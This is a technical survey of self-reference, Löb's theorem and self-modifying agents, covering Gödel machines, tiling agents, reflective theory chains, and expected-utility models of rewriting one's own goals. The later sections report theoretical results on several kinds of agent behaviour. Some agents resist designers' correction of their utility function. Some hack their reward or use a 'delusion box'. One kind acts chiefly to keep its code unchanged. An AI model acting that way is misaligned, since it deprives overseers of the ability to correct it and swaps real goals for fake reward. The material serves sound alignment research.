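Suppose an agent of Carlson's kind runs on program A, which prints the arithmetical sentences the agent knows. Program B prints everything that follows from A's output together with the axiom "program p never halts". In fact p never halts, but the agent can't prove this. An engineer installed A and remembers doing so. The agent has the code of both programs and doesn't know whether either is its own.

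Both the engineer and the agent can check whether a derivation is valid. Both can also run A and confirm that it prints some sentence s, although neither can always establish that A will never print s. But the engineer can go from "A prints s" to "the agent is committed to s". The agent can't, and has to derive s for itself. (It always can, because A is its program.)

The difference matters more when they check soundness. The agent knows that whatever it knows is true. But it cannot know, for every sentence, that the sentence is true if A prints it. If it did, it would know a sentence that A does not print. It cannot certify B either, since B prints everything that A prints. An engineer with stronger principles may be able to prove A sound, and can do the same for B after proving that p never halts.

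Suppose someone proposes to copy A onto a faster computer. The engineer and the agent can both compare the files and confirm that the copy is exact. The engineer concludes that the new system will keep the agent's principles, but the agent learns only that the new system will print whatever A prints.

If the engineer told the agent that it runs on either A or B, the agent could find out which. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence J equivalent to "A and B do not both print J". The agent could reason that if both programs printed J, its own program would print J, so it would know J, and J would be true. But if J is true, the programs do not both print it, which is a contradiction. So they do not both print J, and J is true. Having proved J, the agent knows that its own program prints J. It can then run A and B side by side until one of them prints J, and that one must be its own because the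 other never does.

The agent would then know its own code as well as its own factivity, which Reinhardt's theorem rules out. So a consistent agent of this kind cannot know even that its program is one of two candidates. The engineer's hint was true, but if the agent adopts it as an axiom, the agent acquires commitments that A does not list, and the hint becomes false.

These results are about what can be known with certainty. Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, notes that even if I can't prove that I am a given machine, I may have very good inductive evidence that I am. The agent might compare its first million theorems with A's output and find no discrepancy. It could still be wrong to conclude that it is A, since every theorem of A is also a theorem of B.

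### An agent that reads its own code

A self-modifying agent needs access to its code to rewrite it, and the recursion theorem lets a program obtain its own source even without access to a file. Carlson's agent, which does not know its own program, therefore seems a poor model of a self-modifying agent. Alexander's construction shows that if the agent is certain of its code, it can no longer be certain that its knowledge is true. Gödel seems to have seen both options. In a conversation that Koellner quotes, he said that if a computer were equivalent to our mathematical intuition, we would not know its exact specification or would not know that it works correctly.

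Horsten (2005), in *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability*, quotes Gödel asking at a meeting in 1972 whether there is anything paradoxical in a machine that knows its own program completely. Alexander's machine shows that there need not be. When the machine has proved a sentence, it knows the sentence and knows that it knows it. But because of Löb's theorem, it has no general reason to trust its program's output before deriving it, and it would need such a reason to trust a successor that reasons in the same theory.

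The agent could instead treat the file it reads as evidence. It would then know that its knowledge is true and, without proof, be nearly certain that A is its program. It could also be nearly certain of Con(A), although A never prints it. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, which limits what the agent can prove.

Alexander reports that there are families of machines in which each machine knows the exact code of every other and the factivity of those below it in some ordering, but none knows its own factivity. If the machines know some basic facts about computable ordinals, the ordering must be well founded, so there can be no endless sequence of machines in which each knows the factivity of the next.

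### What the results leave open about actual minds

Since EA_T is consistent with the weak and strong theses, no argument from its axioms can show that the mind is not a machine. Koellner thinks these axioms cover everything that Lucas and the early Penrose explicitly assume. But consistency doesn't show that the mind *is* a machine, and other assumptions might still settle the question.

In 1994 Penrose offered a new argument, which requires a notion of truth that applies to sentences containing the word "true". Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, formalises it in a system called DTK and finds it invalid there. DTK proves Gödel's disjunction but neither proves nor refutes either half. *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends the two steps that Koellner rejects by interpreting them as claims about arithmetical formulas.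 Even then, the argument shows only that a formalism capturing all the arithmetical truths known to us would miss some known truth outside arithmetic. It doesn't show that no such formalism exists.

The idealisation may be a bigger problem than any missing axiom. By K1, the agent knows every truth of logic, and Koellner points out that most of these have more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe. He grants K1 for the sake of argument but is sceptical of the terms of the debate. Raatikainen, reviewing a 2016 collection on Gödel's disjunction, reports similar doubts from other contributors. Shapiro doubts that any notion of idealised knowability is sharp and stable enough to support an argument against mechanism. Timothy Williamson argues that once we start to idealise, we have no principled place to stop until every mathematical truth counts as provable in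 principle. If he is right, K for humans is the set of mathematical truths, and we can't learn anything about how people think from the fact that no program lists K.

Actual people also make mistakes, and any one person proves only finitely many theorems, which infinitely many programs could reproduce. The formal results fit a self-modifying program better because its output is definite, but whether that output satisfies K3 depends on the code. If a bug makes the program print a false sentence, K3 fails for it, even if it also prints every instance of K3. Carlson's theorem shows that some agent can consistently trust its own knowledge without knowing its code. To know whether a particular agent deserves that trust, an outsider still has to prove its program sound.

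## The view that an agent can license its successors by proof

A self-modifying agent may have no outsider available to prove its program sound each time it considers a rewrite. A fourth view is that the agent can do the checking itself, by changing its code only when it has a proof that the change is good enough. It then needs a proof about only one successor at a time, and doesn't have to list or endorse its whole commitment set.

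Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the best-known design of this kind. The machine starts with axioms that describe its code, hardware, environment and utility function, and part of it searches for proofs. When the search finds a proof that switching to a new program has higher expected utility than continuing to search, the machine switches. It can rewrite any part of its code, so the new program may have a different proof searcher or different axioms.

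An agent that could prove in advance everything its successor will ever do would have little use for the successor. A chess program that could predict every move of a better chess program, for example, would already play as well as the better one. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff therefore require that an agent be able to approve a successor without knowing its particular choices. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The agent has to reason from the standard by which the successor chooses, and to do so it needs to trust the successor's proofs.

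### The line that needs trust

The agent that Fallenstein and Soares describe takes a suggested action only if the suggestion comes with a valid proof, in a theory T, of the target theorem: the action is at least as good as what the fallback policy would do. Suppose that action a installs a successor of the same design, with its own suggester and fallback policy, which checks proofs in a theory T′. The agent could try to prove the target theorem for a like this:

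1. The expected utility of a is an average over what the successor might observe next and what it would then do. (A further term covers the chance that something breaks the successor, so that it no longer runs as designed.)
2. If the successor always followed its own fallback policy, a would be at least as good as the agent's present fallback.
3. After any observation, the successor either follows its fallback or takes an action that T′ proves to be at least as good.
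4. Whatever T′ proves is true. So the successor always does at least as well as its fallback.
5. By lines 1, 2 and 4, a is at least as good as the agent's present fallback.

Lines 1 and 2 are assumptions about the environment. The agent can prove line 3 by reading the successor's code. Line 4 is an assumption about logic, and the agent needs to have it as a theorem of T. In symbols, with □′ for "T′ proves",

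T ⊢ ∀n (□′φ(n) → φ(n)).

T generally cannot prove line 4 if the successor keeps the same theory, so that T′ is T, which would be the obvious choice. If φ(n) is 0 = 1, the formula states that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem T can prove this only if it is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, restricting line 4 to the claims the agent cares about doesn't help. If φ(n) is "action n is at least as good as the successor's fallback", T can prove line 4 only if it already proves φ(n) for every n, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy.

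This is the Löbian obstacle. The agent may know everything about its successor's code and still be unable to approve it, even if the successor reasons exactly as the agent does.

Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) gives a simpler case. A machine builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can't act on the report, because it knows only that A is provable. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows how the check will turn out. This only slows the machine down. A successor that will act alone is a bigger problem, because its proofs don't exist yet.

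Some rewrites avoid the obstacle. If T proves that a new program will make exactly the same choices as the old one, but sooner, the agent can compare the two without assuming that either one's proofs are true. The obstacle appears when the successor's choices may differ from the agent's, which is the case the Vingean principle is about.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle also affects Gödel machines, which they describe as suggester-verifier agents whose fallback is to go on being a Gödel machine. Such a machine can't verify a successor that uses the same theory. If its theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could "verify" any policy, including, by luck, an optimal one. The machine can't rule this out, so it also can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

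### The procrastination paradox

Giving the agent line 4 as an axiom does not work. The diagonal lemma supplies a theory T that contains line 4 for T itself, but T is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares also explain the failure without mentioning Gödel.

An agent wants a certain button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, in which case it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. Its fallback is to press. It reasons as follows:

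1. Suppose I wait. At the next step, I will either press the button or have a proof that the button gets pressed even if I wait again.
2. If I have such a proof, its conclusion is true.
3. Either way, the button gets pressed. So waiting is as good as pressing.

The agent waits. At the next step it goes through the same argument and waits again, and nobody ever presses the button.

Each version of the agent relies on a proof by the next version, and so on. Because there is no deadline, this chain of proofs never reaches a version that presses. A deadline would force the last version to press, and all the earlier proofs would then be right. The argument's only assumption about formal proof is line 2, which is the same trust as line 4 above. Fallenstein and Soares report that one attempt to replace proofs with probabilities ran into nearly the same paradox.

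An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't prove line 2, so it falls back on pressing the button. In this example the Löbian obstacle keeps the agent from accepting a bad argument. A repair therefore has to let the agent approve harmless rewrites without letting it approve endless waiting.

### A finite supply of rewrites

The simplest repair uses a different theory for each successor. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with uniform reflection for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can prove line 4 for a successor that uses T₆, because the extra axioms of T₇ state it. The T₆ agent can approve a T₅ agent, and so on. All these theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinite number.

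After seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and can't justify another this way. Each successor also has a weaker theory than its predecessor, which is odd for a method of self-improvement.

Starting higher up gives the agent more rewrites, but never infinitely many. Suppose it begins with T_ω, the union of all the Tₙ. It can approve a successor that uses any Tₙ, but every later rewrite must lower n, so only finitely many remain. Starting at a larger ordinal still allows only finitely many rewrites, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

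### An endless chain, and why the obvious one fails

To allow unlimited rewrites, we could number the theories in the other direction and define each Tₙ as PA together with the axioms "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call such a family a waterfall. The definition picks out exactly one sequence of theories, although it looks circular because every theory depends on the next and none comes last. Stiennon writes up the proof, by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein, in *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined*.

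Unfortunately, all the theories in this sequence are inconsistent. Let A be the sentence "at least one Tₙ is consistent".

1. Every Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), by taking φ to be 0 = 1. So every Tₙ proves A.
2. PA can prove line 1. So PA proves that if some Tₙ is consistent, then a consistent theory that contains PA proves A, and PA + A is therefore consistent.
3. So PA + A proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + A is inconsistent, which means that PA proves "not A".
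4. Every Tₙ contains PA, so every Tₙ proves both A and "not A".

Łełyk and Walsh state the general theorem, which they credit to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. No program can list an infinite sequence of consistent extensions of PA for which PA proves that each extension proves the next one consistent. If T₀ proves T₁ consistent, T₁ proves T₂ consistent, and T₂ proves T₀ consistent, then the three proofs combine into a proof in T₀ of T₀'s own consistency. So three agents that certify one another in a ring have the same problem as one agent that certifies itself.

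The argument fails if each link of the chain holds but PA can't prove that all of them do. Łełyk and Walsh present such a chain, constructed by Albert Visser. If no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, Tₙ has uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁. Otherwise, Tₙ is only a weak base theory. The second case never arises if ZF is consistent, but PA can't prove that it never arises.

These theories are consistent if ZF is. Suppose ZF were inconsistent and n coded its first contradiction. Then Tₙ would be the base theory, and T₀ would be the base theory with n layers of reflection on top, which ZF proves consistent. So ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, or equivalently, that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent. Now suppose T₀ were inconsistent. A finite computation would verify this, so ZF would prove it and therefore prove its own consistency, which a consistent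 ZF can't do. So T₀ is consistent, and since each theory proves the next one consistent, so are all the others.

Consistency isn't enough for an agent, however. Suppose the nth version of the button agent uses Tₙ. It proves that the next version will either press the button or have a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that the button gets pressed later. Tₙ assumes that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, so the agent proves that the button gets pressed, and it waits. Every later version does the same, so the button never gets pressed. Tₙ is consistent but has proved a false sentence. For each particular step, Tₙ can also prove that nobody presses the button at that step, but it can't prove that nobody ever presses it.

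Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own endless sequence of theories has the same defect. Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that those theories are consistent but unsound.

### Trust restricted to "never"

Fallenstein's note describes work with Paul Christiano on a chain in which every theory is sound, but each theory proves the next sound only for Π1 sentences, such as "this program never deletes the log". Proving a theory sound for Π1 sentences amounts to proving it consistent, so Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay had already shown that this kind of chain exists.

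We can build one with a countdown. Let Tₙ be PA together with this sentence: "If m is the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZF, then PA stays consistent through m − n rounds of adding consistency statements." If PA is sound, it stays consistent through any number of rounds, so the sentence is true and every Tₙ is sound. Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁) by considering two cases:

- ZF is inconsistent, with its first contradiction at m. By computation, Tₙ confirms that m is greater than n. It has m − n rounds of consistency, and Tₙ₊₁ assumes only m − n − 1, so Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.
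- ZF is consistent. ZF proves that PA stays consistent through any number of rounds, so it proves every axiom of Tₙ₊₁. A contradiction in Tₙ₊₁ would also be a contradiction in ZF, so Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

An agent that uses Tₙ can approve a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁, which can approve one that uses Tₙ₊₂, and so on without end. No theory in the chain is weaker than PA. An outsider who trusts PA can confirm that all the theories are sound. To confirm that every theory proves the next one consistent, the outsider must also accept that ZF is consistent, which no agent in the chain can prove.

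Many goals aren't Π1 sentences, but Fallenstein and Soares show that one important class can be put in that form. Suppose the agent receives some utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and the steps are weighted so that later ones count for less and the weights have a finite sum. To compare an action with the fallback, the agent has to compare two infinite sums, which it can restate as a claim about all finite stretches of time: for every pair of cut-off points, the action's weighted utility up to the first, plus the most it could still add, is at least the fallback's weighted utility up to the second. If the utilities, the weights and the sum of the weights are all computable rational numbers, a program can test each instance, so the whole claim is Π1 and the chain supports an unlimited series of rewrites.

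"The button eventually gets pressed" doesn't have this form, because no finite wait can refute it. In any case, an agent with discounted utility has less reason to procrastinate. If it gains utility at every step after the press, pressing one step later reduces its total utility.

### How much trust can go on forever

The next question is how much more than Π₁ trust an endless chain allows. Łełyk and Walsh measure trust by n-consistency. A theory is n-consistent if it remains consistent when we add any true Πₙ sentence. This is equivalent to proving no false Σₙ sentence, and also to proving no false Πₙ₊₁ sentence.

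| What each theory proves about the next | Claims by a successor that the agent can then rely on | Can a program list such a chain? |
|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | "It never deletes the log" (Π1) | Yes, with sound theories |
| It is 1-consistent | Also "the button eventually gets pressed" (Σ1) and "every request gets an answer" (Π2) | Yes, with 1-consistent theories |
| It is 2-consistent | Also "from some day on, it makes no more errors" (Σ2) | Not with 2-consistent theories |
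| Every instance of uniform reflection | Any arithmetical claim | Only with theories that prove some falsehoods |

The negative result for 2-consistency is a theorem of Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh. An adaptation of the argument against the waterfall shows why the limit falls there. Suppose a program lists 2-consistent theories, each of which proves the next one 2-consistent. Let F be the sentence that every theory in the list does this. F is true, and it is Π2 because it has the form "for every n there is a proof", so we can add it to every theory in the list without causing a contradiction. But then each theory proves that every link holds, and the earlier argument shows that the theories are inconsistent. A theory that is only 1-consistent might refute F, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

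The 1-consistent chains avoid the procrastination paradox because their proofs are hard to find, even though an agent using one theory can trust the next theory's proof that the button gets pressed. Suppose every version of the agent searched for proofs up to some limit, PA could prove that all these searches finish, and the limits were large enough to include each theory's proof that the next is 1-consistent. Every version would then find the argument for waiting. The button would stay unpressed, and the first theory would have proved a false Σ1 sentence, which a 1-consistent theory can't do. So no such limits exist. The proofs in a 1-consistent chain must grow too long for any search that PA can prove always finishes, and an agent could hardly depend on them in practice.

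Antonio Montalbán and Volodya Shavrukov independently asked whether a 2-consistent chain exists if we drop the requirement that a program list it. Łełyk and Walsh show that the answer depends on how we define the chain. If the defining formula picks out the axioms of each theory, it can be Π1 but not Σ1. If it picks out the code number of a program for each theory, and each theory has to prove "whatever theory comes next is 2-consistent", it can be Π2 but not Σ2. If each theory instead has to prove the 2-consistency of the theory with the particular code number that comes next, they show that no Σ2 formula works as long as each theory can also prove that the formula picks out a successor for it.

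These longer chains exist mathematically, but a self-modifying agent can't follow one by its own computation. A single program can simulate the agent and all its successors, so they would need outside help at infinitely many steps to follow a chain that no program can list.

Some kinds of trust cannot be passed down an endless chain of successors, even if the chain is too complex for any program to generate. *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) shows this for trust in Π¹₁ sentences, which state that every set of numbers has some arithmetical property. A typical example is "This ordering is well founded." The result covers theories of numbers and sets that extend a system called Σ¹₁-AC₀ and prove only true Π¹₁ sentences. If a Σ¹₁ formula can define an infinite sequence of such theories, then not every theory in it can prove that the next one proves only true Π¹₁ sentences.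 An agent that justifies its reflection steps by proving orderings well founded can therefore pass this kind of trust to only finitely many successors.

### One theory with an unknown number in it

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parametric construction lets every agent use the same theory. It adds a constant κ that stands for an unspecified natural number. Under the new axioms, if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

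All the axioms are true whatever number κ stands for, which can be shown by induction. The new axioms are trivially true when κ is 0. If they are true when κ is n, then everything the theory proves is true when κ is n, so the new axioms are also true when κ is n + 1. The theory avoids Löb's theorem because its axioms guarantee the truth of what it proves only after κ is lowered by one.

Suppose the agent wants to show that the log survives the next κ rewrites. If κ is 0, there is nothing to show. Otherwise, it considers a successor that uses the same theory and acts only on a proof that the log survives the κ rewrites after that. The agent can conclude that the log survives κ − 1 of them, which makes κ when it includes the rewrite it is about to make. The successor can use the same argument for its own successor. An outsider who notices that κ could be any number can conclude that the log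 survives every rewrite.

The construction works less well for a claim that doesn't mention κ. If the successor proves "the environment is safe", the agent learns only that either κ is 0 or the environment is safe. When ten agents in a row rely on one another's proofs, the first learns only that either κ is less than 10 or the environment is safe. The number of successive agents that can be trusted this way is still limited, as it was for the agent that began with T₇, but the limit is now unknown.

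### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver changes what counts as permission for his theorem-proving machine to act. Letting it act whenever it has proved either A or "A is provable" isn't enough, because this rule doesn't permit action in two cases where the machine intuitively ought to act. It might prove "A, or A is provable" without proving either half. It might also prove that every instance A(0), A(1), A(2), … is provable without being able to prove that A(n) holds for every n.

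His solution adds a predicate W to arithmetic, where W(A) means that A is assertible, in the sense that some argument gives a perfect rational justification for it. One axiom scheme states that if A, then W(A). Others let W distribute over "and", "or" and "for every n". Weaver leaves out the converse, "if W(A), then A", because it would imply that all justifications are sound, including any that depend on the converse itself. He also gives up the law that W(A) is either true or false. With these restrictions, a sentence L stating that L isn't assertible leads to no contradiction. The system proves that L is false, but it can't prove that L isn't assertible.

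The system then proves that all its theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is too. Weaver adds a "box rule", under which W(A) permits any action that A permits. The machine can now act on its assistant's report that A is provable, because it can derive W(A) from that report, and W(A) permits the same action as A. It can handle the two harder cases in the same way.

Gödel's theorem still holds, because the machine never derives A from W(A) but only behaves as if it had. The box rule serves the same purpose as line 4 did for the suggester-verifier agent, but it is part of the machine's code, and the machine doesn't have to prove it. Somebody else has to make sure it is safe. Weaver shows that it is safe for arithmetical claims if the underlying theory is sound, because then the system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible, or assertibly assertible, and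 so on. Consistency isn't enough. For example, if the underlying theory is PA together with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

This works for an assistant that only proves theorems, and Weaver suggests restricting a self-modifying machine to such cases by limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. A successor that acts alone is harder to approve, because the first agent has to approve all its future judgments together. Weaver handles this case with an infinite series of constants, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. The first agent may act if it proves that its action makes success assertible κ₁ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that …"). The second agent's standard has κ₂ in place of κ₁, and each later agent's standard uses the next constant. Because κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, the first agent can prove that adding one more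 "it is assertible that" to the second agent's standard gives its own. It can therefore approve the second agent, which can approve a third in the same way.

No natural numbers satisfy all these equations, because a natural number can't go down by one forever. The axioms are still consistent, since any proof uses only finitely many of them. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified very large number, and admits that the result is nonstandard. He doubts that the problem has a standard solution unless someone changes the problem. His standard for acting alone also breaks the box rule, unless one introduces infinite degrees of assertibility.

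### Giving up a condition of Löb's theorem

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, applies the obstacle to logics of knowledge and belief. He lists four conditions that together yield Löb's theorem:

- the language contains self-referential sentences;
- an agent that believes "if A then B" and believes A also believes B (Axiom K);
- an agent that believes A also believes that it believes A (Axiom 4);
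- the agent believes every theorem of the logic (necessitation).

Most standard logics of knowledge and belief meet the last three. They also assume that knowledge is true or that beliefs are consistent, so adding self-referential sentences makes them contradictory. Ahrenbach proposes two replacements. Both give up Axiom 4, so an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. In "reasonable" Löb-safe logic, the agent believes A only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows A. "Supported" Löb-safe logic is weaker and requires only that the agent's knowledge not rule this out.

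This may be realistic for people, but it fits poorly with an agent that licenses its actions by proof. For such an agent, believing a statement means having a proof of it in T, so Axiom 4 becomes the derivability condition D2, which holds for any T that contains PA. The agent could give up Axiom 4 only by defining belief differently.

Both logics also keep necessitation and the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. With both in place, a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know this sentence" produces the paradox that Benacerraf noticed in his own reconstruction of Lucas. The paradox doesn't depend on Axiom 4. Epistemic arithmetic avoids the paradox by keeping such sentences out of its language. Ahrenbach's logics block Löb's theorem, but they can't contain all the self-referential sentences he wants them to cover without giving up something else.

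### Asking less of the successor

In all these repairs, the agent tries to prove that its successor's conclusions are true, or something close to that. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* uses a toy problem to suggest a more modest test. Someone asks a program X either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts says yes to chocolate, every successor those programs accept does too, and so on. For any given sentence, X can find out whether PA proves it.

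X could accept only those programs that PA proves to be winners. It would then have trouble accepting a copy of itself, because of the Löbian obstacle. But suppose that X says yes to chocolate and accepts Y exactly when PA proves two things:

- Y says yes to chocolate;
- X would accept every program that Y accepts.

X accepts itself, since PA trivially proves that X would accept whatever X accepts. If PA is sound, X is also a winner, because any Y it accepts says yes to chocolate. X would also accept any Z that Y accepts, so Z says yes too, and the same reasoning applies to every later successor.

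Löb's theorem even helps here. Let X and X′ be two differently written programs that follow this rule, each comparing candidates with itself. If PA proves that X and X′ accept the same programs, then any PA proof that satisfies one can be converted into one that satisfies the other, so they do accept the same programs. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that X and X′ accept the same programs. Each therefore accepts the other.

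X can't prove that it is a winner. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and X would accept a program that refuses chocolate. So a proof in PA that X is a winner would yield a proof of Con(PA). The designer has to accept that PA is sound, but X only has to follow its rule. The rule also makes X conservative, because X rejects any successor that might accept more programs than X would. A successor that followed the same rule using PA + Con(PA) would be just as safe if PA is sound, but X can't prove that X would accept everything this successor accepts. X can therefore keep replacing itself forever with programs that are faster or written differently, but not with one that reasons in a stronger theory and uses that strength to approve more successors.

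In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) write that Löb's theorem created serious obstacles for work on tiling for agents that rely on proof. They instead study agents that maximise expected utility, following Stuart Armstrong's observation that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

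## The view that expected utility and probability keep values stable

On a fifth view, an agent's values are a utility function, which scores possible futures, rather than a list of theorems. The agent keeps this function because replacing it would lead to futures that the function scores lower. Steve Omohundro made this argument informally in 2008. For example, a program whose goal is to win chess games has a reason to keep that goal, because it would win fewer games without it. The agent only has to compare expected values and doesn't have to prove that its successor's theorems are true.

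Whether the argument works depends on how the agent computes those values. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that it works for one kind of agent and fails for two others that a designer could easily build by mistake.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

At each step in this model, the agent chooses an ordinary action, such as a chess move, and the utility function it will use from the next step on. It can always keep its current function. A utility function gives each finite history of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so no agent can collect more than 1/(1−γ) in total.

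To value a rewrite, the agent has to settle which function scores the later steps and whose choices to expect there.

- A hedonistic agent scores each later step by the function it will have at that point.
- An ignorant agent scores later steps by its present function, and expects to go on choosing as it does now, whatever it installs.
- A realistic agent also scores later steps by its present function, but it expects the choices that the installed function will actually produce.

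Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Let γ be 0.9, so that the weights of all the steps add up to 10. Suppose the agent scores 0.6 per step on average while it has its original utility function. After the replacement, it moves at random and scores 0.1 by the original function. The new function governs its choices from the next step, so the present move is still a good one.

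| Agent | Keep the function | Install "always 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Installs it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.5 | Keeps its function |

By the original function, the hedonistic agent ends up with 1.5, although it expected 10.

The theorems generalise each row. For a hedonistic agent, installing "always 1" at every step is optimal in any environment. For an ignorant agent, rewriting itself never changes the expected value, so it may turn itself into anything, including broken code. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs also acts optimally by the original function. The proof is an induction. Suppose the agent considers a policy that would choose badly after some observation. Its beliefs give every observation a positive probability, so installing this policy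 has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the present one, and an optimal agent won't do it. (The installed policy may still be bad in situations that the agent's own choices never lead to.)

In this theorem, the realistic agent can trust its successors because it is a perfect optimiser that computes exactly what each possible successor would do. Under the Vingean principle, an agent can't expect to do this. The Löbian obstacle doesn't come up because no agent in the model has to rely on a conclusion it hasn't already worked out.

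The realistic agent will also resist its designers' attempts to correct its utility function if they gave it the wrong one. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent whose utility function changes as it learns about human values would want to stop learning, and that one that sometimes explores at random would want to stop exploring.

### Keeping the function and losing the point

The chess agent's score depends on what the interface reports. The theorem gives the agent no reason to avoid modifying the chess program, and the agent could make that program report a win after every move without changing its own utility function.

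Ring and Orseau had already studied this kind of shortcut in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They place a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses, which changes the agent's observations using a program the agent supplies. An agent that maximises reward can use the box to show itself a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it gives probability p to the box being real, and would otherwise expect an average reward of 0.6. Using the box is worth at least p per step, while ignoring it is worth at most 0.6p + (1 − p), where the second term assumes the agent would get the maximum reward in a world without a box. So the agent starts using the box when p passes 1/1.4, or about 71%, if not sooner.

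Ring and Orseau argue that an agent whose goal is defined by its observations will use the box too, and so will an agent whose goal is to predict its observations, since it can feed itself a predictable stream. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a lasting reason to avoid the box, because the box provides no information about the world. They note that a Gödel machine would not prevent this. Using the box does raise the utility that the machine is designed to raise.

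Ring and Orseau then let the environment edit the agent's code. In their simplest case, the code is either the original or a "simpleton" that always sets its own reward to 0. An optimal reward-maximiser with a delusion box then receives a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, so it behaves just like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged. Their arguments are mostly informal, but they are short and hard to fault. An outsider who checked only that the agent's utility function was still in place would find nothing wrong with the agent.

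### Small errors that grow

No real agent optimises perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the model of Everitt and colleagues but lets the agent choose a plan worth up to ε less than the best one.

With ε = 0.01, the realistic chess agent could install a policy that plays well for 60 steps and then switches to "always 1". After the switch it loses 0.5 per step, a total discounted loss of 5 measured from the switch. Measured from the start, the loss is 5 × 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.009. This is below ε, so the plan is good enough for the agent to choose.

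In general, if a plan loses δ in expected value from step t on, it loses γ^(t−1)·δ as seen from the start. A tolerance of ε therefore allows δ to reach

min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ) ).

For the chess agent, this bound is about 0.1 after 22 steps, 1 after 44, and 10 after 66, which is all the value the agent has to lose. Tětek and colleagues show that some agents come within a factor of γ of the bound. A near-optimal agent that can't rewrite itself doesn't decay like this, because its loss measured from each new step stays at most ε. The bound also applies only to the average loss. A rewrite that ruins the agent only after a one-in-a-thousand observation lowers expected value by at most 0.01, so the agent may accept it at the start.

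Wrong beliefs and slightly wrong values are less dangerous here. If a perfect optimiser's utility function is off by at most ε = 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1−γ), which is 0.2. If its probabilities for the next observation are off by at most 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. Neither bound grows with time, because the agent never installs anything that it judges to be worse.

Designers who discount the distant future because they care less about it lose almost nothing they value from the decay, but those who discount only because long-term planning is too hard to compute may lose everything. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would decay this fast. They also doubt that telling the agent its own ε would help much, since its reasoning about ε would be subject to the same error.

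### Effective policies and the updateless agent

Demski and colleagues want an agent that does not modify its later self, even without foreseeing what that self will do. They define an agent at one moment as trusting itself at another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that other self.

A policy, in their formalism, is a table that assigns an action to each observation. Some actions rewrite entries in the table. To compare policies that rewrite themselves with policies that don't, they define the *effective policy*. Take a self-modifying action, replace it with an action that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing, and write the changed entries into the table from the start. A robot that rewires its circuits with a soldering iron becomes a robot that only pretends to solder, but already has the new behaviour. Repeating this until no self-modifying actions remain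 gives a policy with the same outward behaviour as the original. (The decision problem has to rule out endless loops of rewrites, and conflicting rewrites whose result would depend on their order.)

Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows why they use it. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once you see heads, paying just loses you $10, so an agent that follows a standard decision theory would refuse. Such an agent would want to rewrite itself before the toss, so its way of deciding does not tile. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything, so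 it pays and has no reason to rewrite itself.

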